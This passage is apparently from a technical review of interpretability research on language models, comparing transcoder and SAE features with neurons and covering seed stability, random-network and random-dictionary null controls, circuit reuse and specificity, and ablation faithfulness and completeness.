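The Dallas example comes from *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), the companion paper to *Circuit Tracing*. The researchers gave Haiku the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" and traced the answer with a CLT. In the graph, Dallas features promote Texas features, and features for the word "capital" promote a group labelled "say a capital". Both routes lead to features for saying "Austin". Some edges also go directly from the Dallas features to the Austin features.

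They then suppressed each group in Haiku itself. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the "say a capital" features. Haiku then named other state capitals. Suppressing the "capital" features weakened the "say a capital" features and left the Texas features largely unchanged.

Arora and colleagues traced similar questions in the chat version of Llama 3.1 8B, without a dictionary. For the Dallas question, RelP selected 257 neurons. The researchers chose 23 with particularly meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups: capital, state, Dallas, Texas, "say a capital" and "say Austin". They multiplied the activations of each group by a factor between −4 and 4, which changed Llama's top answer for every group except "state". Suppressing the Texas neurons changed the answer to the capitals of other states. On most of 50 such questions, changing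 one neuron in layer 23 switched the answer from the capital to the state.

The Llama result shows that an intermediate Texas step can appear in an analysis that uses no learned dictionary. This makes the Haiku graph more believable but doesn't confirm any of its edges, because two models can solve the same problem differently. For example, Haiku might rely mostly on the shortcut while Llama relies on the two steps. The experiments on Haiku itself are still better evidence of how Haiku works.

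The two circuits are also less independent than they look. The researchers already knew the Haiku groups when they chose 23 of the 257 neurons. According to the automatically written descriptions, one of the two "Dallas" neurons responds mainly to Houston and the other to various places in Texas. One of the three "say Austin" neurons has to do with words ending in "un". Someone who had never seen the Haiku graph might have put both "Dallas" neurons in the Texas group, which would remove the first step of the circuit. Both methods also freeze attention and normalisation, so any resulting error could affect both circuits.

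### Transcoder features that copy neurons

Comparing features and neurons within one model avoids the problem of different models having different mechanisms. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders*, by Stepan Shabalin and Mateusz Piotrowski, does this for 13 open transcoders trained on Gemma, Qwen and Llama models. They had noticed that graphs made with transcoders and with neurons overlapped a great deal. Many features had a corresponding neuron that was active on the same text, promoted the same words and had similar connections.

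To count such pairs, they compared weights. A gated neuron has two reading directions, so they first had to reduce these to one. When the gate is strongly positive, the activation is approximately $(w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)$, and the direction in which it grows fastest is

$$(w_{\text{up}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{gate}} + (w_{\text{gate}} \cdot x)\,w_{\text{up}}$$

If the two products are about equally large, this points along $w_{\text{up}} + w_{\text{gate}}$ when both are positive. When $w_{\text{up}} \cdot x$ is negative, it points along $w_{\text{up}} - w_{\text{gate}}$, and the activation is also negative, so the neuron writes in the opposite direction. Each neuron therefore behaves like two features, one for each sign of its activation.

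A *neuron feature* is a transcoder feature whose reading and writing directions both have a cosine similarity above a threshold (0.6 or 0.7) with those of the same neuron. Both directions matter. Shabalin and Piotrowski sampled features that all wrote in nearly the same direction as some neuron. When the reading directions also matched closely, the neuron's activation predicted almost perfectly whether the feature was active. When the reading directions had a cosine similarity below 0.5, it predicted this only a little better than chance.

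Neuron features are usually a small part of the dictionary, but they are active often. At the 0.6 threshold, they accounted for 38% to 83% of all feature activity in a layer two-thirds of the way through each model, and in most cases for more than half. At a threshold of 0.7, averaged over the second half of the model, the range is 14% to 59%.

They are common in circuits too. In the last third of the layers, they made up at least 40% of the feature nodes in attribution graphs for eight of nine transcoders, and about 38% for the ninth. In the first third of the layers, they made up at most a third of the nodes, and usually a smaller share after heavier pruning.

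Researchers could redraw a good part of many late-layer graphs using neurons in place of features. This is reassuring about those nodes, since each has a counterpart in the model, but it also means that the dictionary contributes less there than its size suggests. The main difference is that the features are more selective. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the typical feature with a matching neuron was active about a third as often as that neuron.

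### Whether the other features follow the layer's computation

Olah proposed matching Jacobians as a penalty during training. Shabalin and Piotrowski use the Jacobian to judge transcoders that others have already trained. Their measure, *Jacobian alignment*, is the cosine similarity between the MLP's Jacobian and the transcoder's, with each matrix treated as one long vector:

$$\frac{\sum_{ij} (J_{\text{MLP}})_{ij}\,(J_{\text{TC}})_{ij}}{\|J_{\text{MLP}}\|_F\,\|J_{\text{TC}}\|_F}$$

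The transcoder's Jacobian is a sum with one term for each active feature, so they could also calculate it for some of the features and leave out the rest. For a Gemma Scope transcoder on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B, the alignment was:

| Features included | Jacobian alignment |
|---|---|
| All | about 0.3 |
| Neuron features only | about 0.3 |
| All others | about 0.05 |

In late layers, the most active neurons did better than the transcoders by 0.1 to 0.2 when the number of active units was the same.

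The test does not appear to favour neuron features, even though the MLP's Jacobian is itself a sum over neurons. Suppose ten neurons are equally active and together represent one concept, with perpendicular reading directions and perpendicular writing directions. A feature that copies one of the ten has an alignment of $1/\sqrt{10} \approx 0.32$, and so does a feature that reads the sum of all ten reading directions and writes the sum of all ten writing directions. The test should therefore detect a feature that correctly captures a concept spread over several neurons, and the low score of the other features is evidence against them.

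It is less clear how much poor alignment with the Jacobian counts against transcoder features in a circuit. The Jacobian describes what happens after a tiny change to the input, whereas circuit experiments usually switch features off or reverse them. A feature could respond wrongly to small changes and still predict the effect of a large one. Shabalin and Piotrowski didn't test this, and they measured alignment only for JumpReLU transcoders. Part of the Jacobian may also be interference between concepts that share neurons, and Olah thinks a good transcoder should leave that interference out.

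### Seeds and starting weights

The retraining studies described earlier used SAEs. Shabalin and Piotrowski did the same experiment with transcoders. They trained pairs of TopK transcoders that differed only in their seed, on layer 22 of Gemma 3 4B with 64 features active per token. They counted a feature as shared if its reading and writing directions each had a cosine above 0.7 with those of a single feature in the other run.

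| Dictionary size | Shared | Neuron features | Both | Activity from shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,000 | 9,800 | 8,100 | 7,600 | 29.6% |
| 65,000 | 13,000 | 10,200 | 9,600 | 24.9% |
| 128,000 | 16,500 | 11,800 | 11,100 | 21.6% |
| 256,000 | 20,400 | 14,200 | 12,600 | 20.4% |
| 1 million | 22,000 | 11,500 | 10,500 | 13.7% |

Increasing the dictionary from 256,000 features to a million added only 1,600 shared features. The total of 22,000 is close to 20,480, which is the count if each of the layer's 10,240 neurons is counted once for each sign. Most of the shared features were neuron features at every size except the largest, where slightly under half were. The last column is worrying for circuits because, with the largest dictionary, over 86% of the activity came from features that had no match in the second run. Many of the nodes in a graph would presumably be features of this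 kind.

The starting weights help to explain this. In a TopK transcoder, the neuron features turned so far during training that their reading directions were unrelated to their starting directions (median cosine near 0). For the other features, the median cosine was 0.48. Random directions in a space this large are almost perpendicular, so these features still pointed partly along the starting directions set by the seed.

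With JumpReLU training, by contrast, most active features moved far from their starting directions. A JumpReLU transcoder with 262,000 features had 67,000 shared features but only 13,000 neuron features, so at least 54,000 features reappeared in the second run without copying a neuron. Shabalin and Piotrowski have no explanation for these. They state in their abstract that only neuron features correspond stably to something in the MLP, which is too strong as a general claim, especially since most of the 13 open transcoders use JumpReLU.

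They also started each feature's reading direction at a neuron's reading direction, plus a little noise. The share of features whose reading direction had a cosine similarity above 0.5 with some neuron's then rose from 11% to 92%, and training reached the same loss sooner. So how closely a dictionary resembles the model's neurons can depend on where its training starts, and the difference doesn't show up in the reconstruction error.

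Another experiment trained an ordinary gated MLP, without the dictionary's sparsity, to imitate layer 17 of the same model. With as many neurons as the original, the copy left only 2.3% of the variance in the layer's output unexplained, and 72.6% of the original neurons had a match in it. This supports Olah's view that having to reproduce a layer's output limits how much the method can differ from the original. Still, over a quarter of the original neurons had no match, even though the copy had the same size and form. In a copy with half as many neurons, only 28.2% of the original neurons had a match.

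There is less evidence for CLTs. In two open CLTs, features whose reading directions were closer to a neuron's wrote less to later layers, with correlations between −0.59 and −0.93 depending on the layer and model. Shabalin and Piotrowski combine this with their Jacobian results and suggest, as a preliminary finding, that cross-layer connections are not faithful to the model. The correlation alone is weak evidence for this, because it could also appear if the connections were faithful. A neuron writes only to its own layer, so a feature that copies one would not need to write to later layers, while a feature that correctly merges the work of several layers would write to all of them and might not resemble any single neuron.

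### Line breaks and addition

When text is wrapped at a fixed width, a model has to track the length of the current line to predict where it ends. Gurnee and colleagues found features in Haiku that are each most active at a certain number of characters from the start of the line. Shabalin and Piotrowski looked for such features in Gemma 3 4B by wrapping passages of *Pride and Prejudice* at widths from 30 to 80 characters and recording how active each feature and neuron was at each position.

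Seven of the eight clearest position features in layer 20 followed the activity of a single neuron. Most of these also had weights that matched the neuron's, but one had a similar activity curve and different weights. For the eighth feature, 462 neurons had similar curves and none had matching weights, so a similar curve is weak evidence by itself that a feature corresponds to a neuron. The clearest examples also overstate how common neuron features are. Across all layers, 142 features passed a looser test for having a single peak, and only 27 were neuron features.

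The addition case started from neurons. Feucht and colleagues had traced addition in Llama 3.1 8B to 28 neurons in layer 18, whose responses repeat every 2, 5, 10, 20, 50 or 100 numbers. Shabalin and Piotrowski searched three transcoders for features that write into the same small subspace as these neurons. In the largest public one they found 87. Of these, 63 wrote in nearly the same direction as one of the neurons, and the other 24 matched only partly. They then removed what each group contributed to the layer's output:

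| What they removed | Accuracy on addition |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 94.3% |
| The 24 partly matching features | no noticeable change |
| The 63 closely matching features | 75.2% |
| All 87 features | 30.6% |
| The 28 neurons | 23.6% |

They conclude that the 63 features account for the model's accuracy and that the other 24 are artifacts of incomplete training. The figures don't quite support this. Removing the 63 lowers accuracy by 19 points and removing the 24 lowers it by almost nothing, but removing both lowers it by 64. So the 24 matter a great deal once the 63 are gone. Perhaps each group can partly compensate for the loss of the other, or perhaps accuracy falls sharply only when very little of the signal remains. In either case, features aren't necessarily artifacts just because removing them has no effect.

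Neurons with periodic responses are essential for addition in Llama, so a periodic response alone is no reason to suspect that a feature is an artifact. This is relevant to Haiku's addition graph, where Ameisen and colleagues suspect that some periodic features are artifacts.

### What neurons miss

Neurons are a much weaker basis than learned features in the early layers. Shabalin and Piotrowski collected 1,500 common word pairs, such as "social security", and looked in the first six layers for the unit that best detected each pair. They then checked whether the text that activated this unit most strongly contained the pair. In Gemma 3 4B, it did for 75.6% of the pairs when the units were transcoder features and for none when they were neurons. The size of this advantage depends on the dictionary, though. In Qwen 3 4B, the figure was 21.7% for a transcoder with a nested design, 2.6% for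 an ordinary TopK transcoder and 0.6% for neurons.

The model may represent each of these word pairs across many neurons, in which case the transcoder does what a dictionary is meant to do by combining the pieces into one feature. But a common word pair also recurs often in the training data, so its feature could be a datapoint feature like the one in Olah's toy transcoder. Shabalin and Piotrowski are unsure to what extent the model represents these pairs.

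Neurons are also harder to interpret when they are only weakly active. In one test, the language model Claude Haiku 4.5 was given ten texts that activated one unit and ten that activated another, and had to decide which unit an additional text activated. It did about as well for neurons as for transcoder features when the texts came from the strongest activations, but noticeably worse for neurons when they came from the whole range. A label based on a neuron's strongest examples can therefore be wrong on a prompt where the neuron is only slightly active.

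A transcoder can sometimes resolve this ambiguity by combining neurons. When Gemma 3 4B translates the Russian word for "red", three neurons in layer 22 are active, and none of them is specific to red. One also responds to "transparent", another to colours in general, and the third to similar-sounding words such as "ted" and "teddy". A TopK transcoder had two features that responded only to "red" and whose writing directions were roughly weighted sums of a few neurons. In the graph from a Gemma Scope transcoder, however, the relevant features were copies of the three neurons, and at least one was just as ambiguous as the original. The same prompt thus produced a graph with specific "red" features with one dictionary and without them with another. (The two dictionaries were trained at different points around the MLP, which may be part of the reason.)

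Overall scores don't show which basis is better. With 10 to 100 units active per token, the Gemma Scope transcoders gave attribution graphs with higher replacement scores than neurons did, but the researchers' own TopK transcoders didn't. When the researchers replaced the MLPs outright, neurons kept the model's predictions closer to the original's than transcoders did, but only after they had trained a linear correction for the neurons, partly on that same measure. The transcoders got no such correction. Even with the correction, neurons reconstructed the MLP outputs much less accurately than transcoders did.

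It is also uncertain how much of a model's behaviour depends on small groups of neurons. In *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) searched Llama 3.1 8B for groups of neurons that mattered together across ten million prompts. They counted a group as explaining a set of layers on a new prompt if the prediction changed substantially when they removed the group from those layers, changed substantially when they removed nearly all the neurons there, and stayed almost the same when they kept the group but removed nearly all the other neurons there. Groups of up to 128 neurons explained at least one layer on 10.3% of new prompts, compared with 3% for a random baseline. The search covered only the last token of each prompt and could have missed many groups. When Shilov and colleagues checked their ranking method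 on addition, its 40 top-ranked neurons included 17 of the 28 that Feucht and colleagues had identified.

One of the groups consists of six neurons, each in a different layer, that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". Removing all six usually changed the prediction drastically, but removing any one of them made almost no difference. Shilov and colleagues describe this as redundant voting. A graph of neurons would show six nodes in successive layers, which a reader could easily mistake for six steps of a computation. A CLT could represent them as a single feature, which would probably be more accurate here.

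## Controls with random networks, random dictionaries and unrelated tasks

Shilov and colleagues compared their groups of neurons with a random baseline. This kind of comparison is a *null control*, in which researchers run the same procedure where the thing they are looking for is absent. If the results are just as good there, good results elsewhere are weak evidence that the thing exists.

An accurate label is evidence that a feature reflects something the model learned only to the extent that such features get accurate labels more often than other features do. If 90% of the features that reflect learning get an accurate label and 80% of the others do too, an accurate label multiplies the odds that a feature reflects learning by only 0.9/0.8, or about 1.1. If the second figure were 10%, it would multiply the odds by nine.

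### Language models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on the residual streams of Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on randomised versions of the same models. In one version, they replaced every weight matrix with random numbers with the same mean and variance. In another, they did the same but kept the trained embeddings. A third used the weights Pythia had before training.

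To create a case where labels should fail, they also replaced each token's embedding in the trained model with fresh random noise. The word "bank" then enters the model as a different vector each time it occurs, so the model's activity no longer depends on which words are in the text.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote explanations for 100 features from each SAE, based on texts that activated each feature. It then used each explanation to judge whether the tokens marked in a text were the ones that activated the feature. On Pythia-6.9B, the scores for the trained and randomised models overlapped, while the noise control scored near chance. The SAEs also reconstructed the randomised models' activity about as well as the trained model's in many settings. Randomised models that kept the means and variances of the trained weights resembled the trained model more closely than the model with untrained weights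 did, perhaps because the size of the weights affects how activity grows from layer to layer.

In the smallest models, though, the randomised versions had noticeably worse label scores. This fits an earlier result from Bricken and colleagues, who could tell a trained one-layer model from a random one by its label scores. Heap and colleagues also cite a study of chess-playing transformers, in which SAEs found much more meaningful structure in trained models than in untrained ones. They suggest that language is unusual because its concepts are already sparse in the input. A useful chess concept, such as a knight fork, need not be rare in the way that a word like "serendipitous" is.

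In the larger models, the clearest difference was in what the features responded to. The researchers took the texts that activated each feature most strongly and calculated how its activation was spread over different tokens:

$$H = -\sum_v p_v \ln p_v$$

Here $p_v$ is the share of the activation that falls on token $v$. A feature that responds to a single token has an entropy of 0, and one that responds equally to 50 tokens has an entropy of about 3.9. In trained models, the entropy rose with depth. In randomised models it was generally lower and did not rise, so their features mostly responded to one or a few tokens. A feature that responds only to the word "bank" is easy to label accurately, which may be why the average scores were so high.

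A random network can preserve such features without having learned anything. If a vector $x$ is a sum of sparse properties, $x = Dz$, then multiplying it by any matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx = (WD)\,z$$

Only the directions of the properties $z$ have changed, so an SAE may still be able to find them. Random networks may also add some apparent sparsity. When Heap and colleagues passed data through a small random MLP, SAEs could encode the output more sparsely than the input at the same accuracy, even when the input was unstructured noise. They leave open which of the two effects explains the results for Pythia.

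So an SAE on a random model may correctly describe what is there, namely the words of the text. This doesn't make the features of trained models spurious, and Heap and colleagues say they are not claiming that it does. They argue that a high average label score is not enough to show that an SAE has found learned computation. They recommend including randomised models as a routine baseline and developing measures of how abstract a feature is.

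A feature that reappears under many seeds is better evidence of learned structure than a feature that is easy to label. Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their retraining experiment on a GPT-2 with random weights. They call this a "dead-salmon" control, after a brain-imaging study in which standard methods found "activity" in a dead fish. In the trained GPT-2, about half of the features had reappeared under nearly every seed. With random weights, the stable share fell sharply and unstable features dominated, across a wide range of thresholds for what counts as a match, but automatic label scores could still be high.

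If the random model's features simply detect words, it is a little odd that they were so unstable. One possible reason is that GPT-2 has about 50,000 tokens and these dictionaries had only 16,384 features, so each run may have grouped the tokens differently.

### Dictionaries with random parts

The reverse control keeps the trained model but holds part of the dictionary at or near its random starting values. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026) compares fully trained SAEs with three versions restricted in this way. In the *frozen decoder*, each feature has a fixed random decoder direction. In the *soft-frozen decoder*, that direction can change but must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting point. In the *frozen encoder*, each feature has a fixed random encoder direction, and training can adjust only its threshold and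 decoder direction.

They trained these SAEs on Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens, and scored them in four ways, including reconstruction and sparse probing, which measured how well the single most relevant feature could identify a property such as sentiment. In another test, GPT-4o-mini described each of 200 features, and a separate copy used the descriptions to sort texts by whether they activated the feature.

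The fourth was an editing test. The researchers tried to make the model place Paris in Japan by replacing some of the feature activations on "Paris" with those on "Tokyo". They used a trained mask to choose which ones to replace. The score averages how often the edit changed the intended fact and how often it left other facts unchanged, such as the language people speak in Paris.

These are the results for one SAE design (BatchTopK, a version of TopK that selects the most active features across a whole batch of tokens) in the middle of Gemma 2 2B, with an L0 of 160:

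| SAE | Variance explained | Sparse probing | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Descriptions were about as accurate for the soft-frozen SAE (0.88) as for the trained one (0.90).

Korznikov and colleagues summarise this by saying that the baselines "match" trained SAEs, which is too strong. For probing, they quote 0.69 for the frozen-decoder baseline against 0.72 for trained SAEs, and for editing, 0.73 for the soft-frozen baseline against 0.72. No single baseline did that well on everything. In their significance tests, which cover two SAE designs and three layers across the two models, the trained SAE was significantly better in all 30 comparisons of reconstruction, 21 of 30 for probing and 20 of 30 for editing. Each comparison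 used only three seeds, so some real differences may not have reached significance.

On the editing test, an edit that did nothing would score about 0.5, because it would change none of the intended facts but leave all the others alone. The frozen decoder's edits, at 0.554, therefore had little effect, while the soft-frozen decoder's score of 0.728 equals the trained SAE's. In a later layer of Gemma, even the trained SAEs scored only 0.51, so the test could hardly have separated good dictionaries from bad ones there.

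The soft-frozen decoder is also less random than it sounds. A direction at the limit of its range can be written as

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,u$$

where $r$ is the random starting direction and $u$ is any direction perpendicular to it. Training can choose $u$, so a feature can reach a cosine of 0.6 with a direction that matters to the model. The best match among 73,728 purely random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions would have a cosine of only about 0.09. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of any feature being able to turn all the way to a given direction is below $10^{-315}$. That is correct, but a feature can be useful without turning all the way.

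Still, the scores fell only modestly under tighter limits. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, which limits the learned part to 0.31, probing fell from 0.659 to 0.637 and editing from 0.728 to 0.681. The researchers suspect that ordinary training also relies on small adjustments to random directions. In one JumpReLU SAE, reconstruction had reached 0.80 after 5% of training, compared with 0.86 at the end, and most writing directions had barely moved.

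The label scores are less surprising because a description depends on which texts activate a feature, and both decoder baselines train the reading directions as usual. Only the frozen-encoder baseline tests labels for features with random reading directions. About 30% of those features scored above 0.7, a much lower rate than for trained features, though it is striking that a random direction with a learned threshold can produce an accurate label at all.

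A seed stability test would probably detect the soft-frozen dictionaries. If two of them, trained from different seeds, learn the same $u$, the random parts of the two features are still almost perpendicular. The cosine between the features is therefore about $0.6^2 = 0.36$, far below the usual threshold of 0.7.

### Good reconstruction with the wrong features

Korznikov and colleagues also tested trained SAEs on artificial data with known features. They drew 3,200 random directions in 100 dimensions and made each data point by adding about 20 of them. The SAEs had 3,200 features and an L0 of 20, so their size and sparsity matched the data.

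When all the true features were equally common, three of the four designs (BatchTopK, JumpReLU and a nested design called Matryoshka) explained about two-thirds of the variance but recovered almost none of the features. BatchTopK found 3 of the 3,200 true directions with a cosine above 0.8. TopK found 99.9% of them, so the data contained the information needed to recover them.

In a second version, some features were thousands of times more common than others, as in real text. All four designs then explained about 71% of the variance, but TopK recovered only 43% of the features and the others 7–9%, nearly all of them among the most common. The most common 8% of features account for about 55% of all activity in these data, so an SAE can reconstruct much of the data while missing most of the features. Rare concepts are therefore the most likely to be missing from a circuit graph.

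The artificial data are harder than real activations in that 20 features are active per 100 dimensions, compared with about 7 in the Gemma SAEs above, but easier in that the features occur independently.

TopK recovered features well on the artificial data, but on Gemma its frozen versions were again competitive on the four scores. Korznikov and colleagues take this as a sign that the good recovery was specific to the artificial data. But if the scores don't measure whether a dictionary has found the right features, they can't show that TopK failed to find them in Gemma. The researchers describe their results as a criticism of how people evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs in general.

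### Circuits that recur, and circuits that belong to a task

A circuit for addition should have mostly the same parts for different sums, and it should differ from a circuit for answering science questions. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (Li and Subramani, 2026) calls these properties *consistency* and *specificity*. It tests five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters on six tasks: addition, true-or-false logic, identifying which of two named people receives something, questions about the colours of objects in a passage, and two sets of science questions.

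For each of 1,000 examples of a task, they ranked the model's units by estimated effect and kept the top 10% as that example's circuit $C_i$. Units that appeared in at least half of these circuits formed the task circuit $S$. Consistency is then the average share of an example's circuit that the task circuit covers:

$$\text{Reuse} = \frac{1}{1000}\sum_{i=1}^{1000} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

The test for specificity compared the loss of accuracy from removing a task's own circuit with the average loss from removing the other five tasks' circuits.

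When the units were attention heads and whole MLP layers, the median reuse was 88.6%, but the specificity gap averaged only 0.7 percentage points, so removing another task's circuit hurt performance on a task about as much as removing its own. With individual neurons, the median reuse was 3.9% and the gap was 29.4 points. Both patterns held when the researchers replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

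The coarse circuits are highly consistent partly because they draw heavily on a small set of MLP layers. Gemma 2 2B has 208 heads and 26 MLP layers, so the top 10% is about 24 components. For addition, the average circuit contained 23.7 of the 26 MLP layers. A circuit that includes almost every MLP layer will recur on every example and every other task. In Llama 3.2 3B, all six task circuits shared 17 components, 14 of which were MLP layers. One of the other three was an attention head that mostly attends to the start of the text.

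Another reason for caution about consistency is that a circuit can recur very reliably in a model that can hardly do the task. In OLMo 2 1B, whose developers released checkpoints from throughout its training, reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens and then declined, while accuracy was around chance for most of training.

A few components mattered mainly for one task, addition. Removing those found only in the addition circuit eliminated 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks. For each of the other five tasks, removing the components found only in its circuit damaged other tasks about as much as the task itself, or more.

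Changing the ranking method sometimes changed a circuit more than changing the task did. Li and Subramani ranked components with RelP and with an older gradient method. The two methods' coarse circuits for the same task shared only 23% of their combined components, while the older method's circuits for two different tasks shared 56%.

### The same test with SAE features

One might hope that features would combine the consistency of the coarse circuits with the specificity of neurons. Li and Subramani tried this on Gemma 2 2B, using public SAEs for the residual stream after each of its 26 layers. They kept each SAE's error in place, as Marks and colleagues had. The averages over the six tasks were:

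| Unit | Number in the model | Reuse | Extra loss from removing a task's own circuit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP layers | 234 | 91–100% | −0.2% |
| Neurons | 239,616 | 9.4% | 29.7% |
| SAE features | 425,984 | 17.3% | 28.3% |

(The reuse of heads and MLP layers is a range over tasks, and the last column is a percentage of the model's normal accuracy.)

The features behaved much like neurons. Most of their advantage in reuse came from addition, where reuse was 41% for features and 4% for neurons. On the logic task and the science questions, reuse was between 2% and 5%. Feature circuits averaged 226 units, compared with 2,242 for neuron circuits, so they were shorter to read. SAEs with four times as many features had about the same reuse on two of the three tasks tested and slightly less on addition, so feature splitting in larger dictionaries is probably not the main reason for the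 low reuse.

The task with two named people shows that a circuit can recur across examples without including the features that determine the answer. Removing the 256 features that the examples had in common left accuracy at 100%, but removing each example's own top features drastically lowered the probability of the correct name. Li and Subramani conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while different features pick out the right person in each example.

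Low reuse does not always count against a circuit. Different sums plausibly need different features, as with the table of final digits in Haiku, and a feature for the name "Anna" is irrelevant to a sentence about Tom. Grouping related features into supernodes might reveal a common structure that is not visible in single features. Li and Subramani did not test groups of features or use transcoders, but their result is still a reason not to treat the graph for one prompt as the model's method for a task. A researcher who finds a clear pathway for 36 + 59 still has to check how much of it appears for other sums, and whether suppressing it leaves unrelated tasks intact.

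### A null control for the edges

The experiments with random networks and random dictionaries all test single features. A node's label depends on what the feature reads, while its outgoing edges depend on what the feature writes. In the soft-frozen SAEs, labels were almost as accurate as in trained SAEs, even though the writing directions were mostly random. A transcoder with the same defect could have well-labelled nodes connected by partly arbitrary edges. Korznikov and colleagues note that their method would also work on transcoders, but they did not run it on them and don't claim that the same gaps would appear.

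A graph of a randomised model would be less useful for checking the edges, because a local replacement model would match a random network as exactly as a trained one. Some of the edges might also be right, since a random network still computes its output by some mechanism. Researchers could use such a graph to test whether readers find a convincing story where the model has learned nothing, but they would have to keep the trained model and alter the dictionary to test whether the dictionary captures a mechanism.

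The simplest alteration would be to shuffle the writing directions among a layer's features without changing their labels or activations. This would ruin the reconstruction, so the error nodes would grow, and any properly trained transcoder would look good by comparison. A soft-frozen transcoder would be a more demanding control if, like the SAEs, it still reconstructed well. Researchers could graph the same prompts with the soft-frozen and properly trained transcoders, then test which graphs better predict the effects of the same interventions in the original model.

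Pruned graphs also need a baseline, because even pure noise has some edges that are larger than others. If the edges into a feature were independent draws from a normal distribution centred on zero, the largest half would carry 80% of the total absolute weight. Ameisen and colleagues typically keep about a tenth of the nodes for 80% of the influence, so their graphs are considerably more concentrated than this crude model of noise. Part of the difference could arise because some features are much more active than others. Graphs from a soft-frozen transcoder would have the same kind of uneven activity, so they would better indicate how much concentration to expect from a poor dictionary.

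## Ablation and steering in the original model

The most direct way to test whether a graph describes the model is to change the original model and compare the result with the graph's prediction. Researchers either remove a feature's contribution (*ablation*) or reverse it, amplify it or add it where it was absent (*steering*).

Making the same change in the local replacement model would test almost nothing, because the graph's edges come from that model's weights. In the Dallas graph worked by hand earlier, the Texas feature contributes 1.8 to the Austin feature and 1.0 directly to the logit. Switching it off in the local replacement model lowers the Austin feature from 3.0 to 1.2 and the logit from 3.0 to 0.2, and deleting the node from the graph gives the same numbers. The two results can differ only if the change pushes some feature across its threshold. In the original model, the later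 MLP layers use their own neurons to compute new outputs from the altered residual stream, so the logit might fall by 2.8, by much less, or not at all.

Even in the original model, some of the agreement between graph and experiment follows from how the edges are calculated. Suppose a graph shows feature A activating B, B activating C, and C raising the score of a word. To suppress A, researchers subtract what it writes from the residual stream. B's input then falls by an amount that depends on A's writing direction and B's reading direction, which they also used to calculate the edge. Ameisen and colleagues acknowledge that this makes direct edges "nearly forced to be confirmed" when attention is frozen. The experiment mainly tests whether C and the word's score also change, because the effect has to pass through the model's own MLP layers to reach them.

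Their experiments also keep the attention patterns fixed as they were before the change, so neither the graph nor the experiments show whether the model would have attended to different tokens.

### Ablation faithfulness and ablation completeness

Marks and colleagues test a whole circuit at once. Their faithfulness score, introduced earlier, is the share of the model's preference for the right answer that survives when every node outside the circuit takes its average value. A circuit can score well and still leave out a second route that does the same job. To check for this, they average the circuit's own nodes, keep everything else and calculate the share in the same way:

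$$\text{completeness} = \frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

Here $m$ is the preference, $M$ is the full model, $C$ is the circuit and $\varnothing$ is the model with every node averaged. The ideal value of this *ablation completeness* is 0, because the rest of the model should be unable to do the task without a complete circuit. (The completeness score of an attribution graph is a different quantity, for which higher is better.)

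Suppose the full model prefers the right verb by 4, and by 0 when every node is averaged. Information about the subject reaches the verb through two routes, P and Q, and a researcher has found only P. The scores for P depend on how the routes combine:

| How the routes combine | Preference with P alone | Preference with Q alone | Faithfulness of P | Completeness of P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Their effects add up | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
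| Either is enough | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If either route is enough on its own, P gets a perfect faithfulness score even though the researcher has missed half of the mechanism. If both routes are necessary, P gets a score of 0 even though the model can't do the task without P.

Marks and colleagues could eliminate Pythia-70M's performance on subject-verb agreement by ablating only a few features, even when they left all the SAE errors in place. Doing the same with neurons required ablating hundreds. The model needed those few features, but they were not necessarily enough for the task, since the 86-node circuit described earlier had a faithfulness of only 0.21.

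That figure is for one circuit, not an average over all the circuits studied. The researchers set this circuit's threshold high so that people could label its nodes. The figure looks low beside their finding that fewer than 100 nodes explain most of the model's performance, but that finding averages over four sentence types, and this type may be harder than the others. In any case, a high score for a large circuit is weak evidence of how well the smaller circuit that someone has read and labelled explains the behaviour.

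### What the error terms carry

The circuits of Marks and colleagues may include error terms, which carry whatever the SAEs failed to reconstruct. To see how much the circuits depended on these terms, the researchers removed them and measured faithfulness again. Removing the errors in the attention and MLP outputs did moderate damage, but removing those in the residual stream severely disrupted the model and limited the faithfulness that even the largest circuits could reach.

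The difference makes sense, because an MLP's error affects only what that layer adds, whereas an error in the residual stream affects everything earlier layers have written. Pythia-70M has six layers with an SAE on the stream after each, so the losses can also build up. The SAEs missed at most 15% of the variance at any one place, yet the model could not work properly without the missing part, so a small share of the variance can have a large effect on behaviour.

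Shi and colleagues reach the same conclusion about attribution graphs, where the local replacement model matches the original exactly partly because it includes error nodes. They accept a successful replacement as evidence that the features can stand in for part of the model, but it does not yet explain how the model computes its answer.

### Removing features by their meaning

Marks and colleagues also tested whether people can use a feature's label to predict what ablating it will do. They trained a classifier on top of Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses, using only biographies of male professors and female nurses. The classifier could therefore succeed by detecting gender, and it mostly relied on that. On a balanced set of biographies, its answers matched the person's profession 61.9% of the time and their gender 87.4%.

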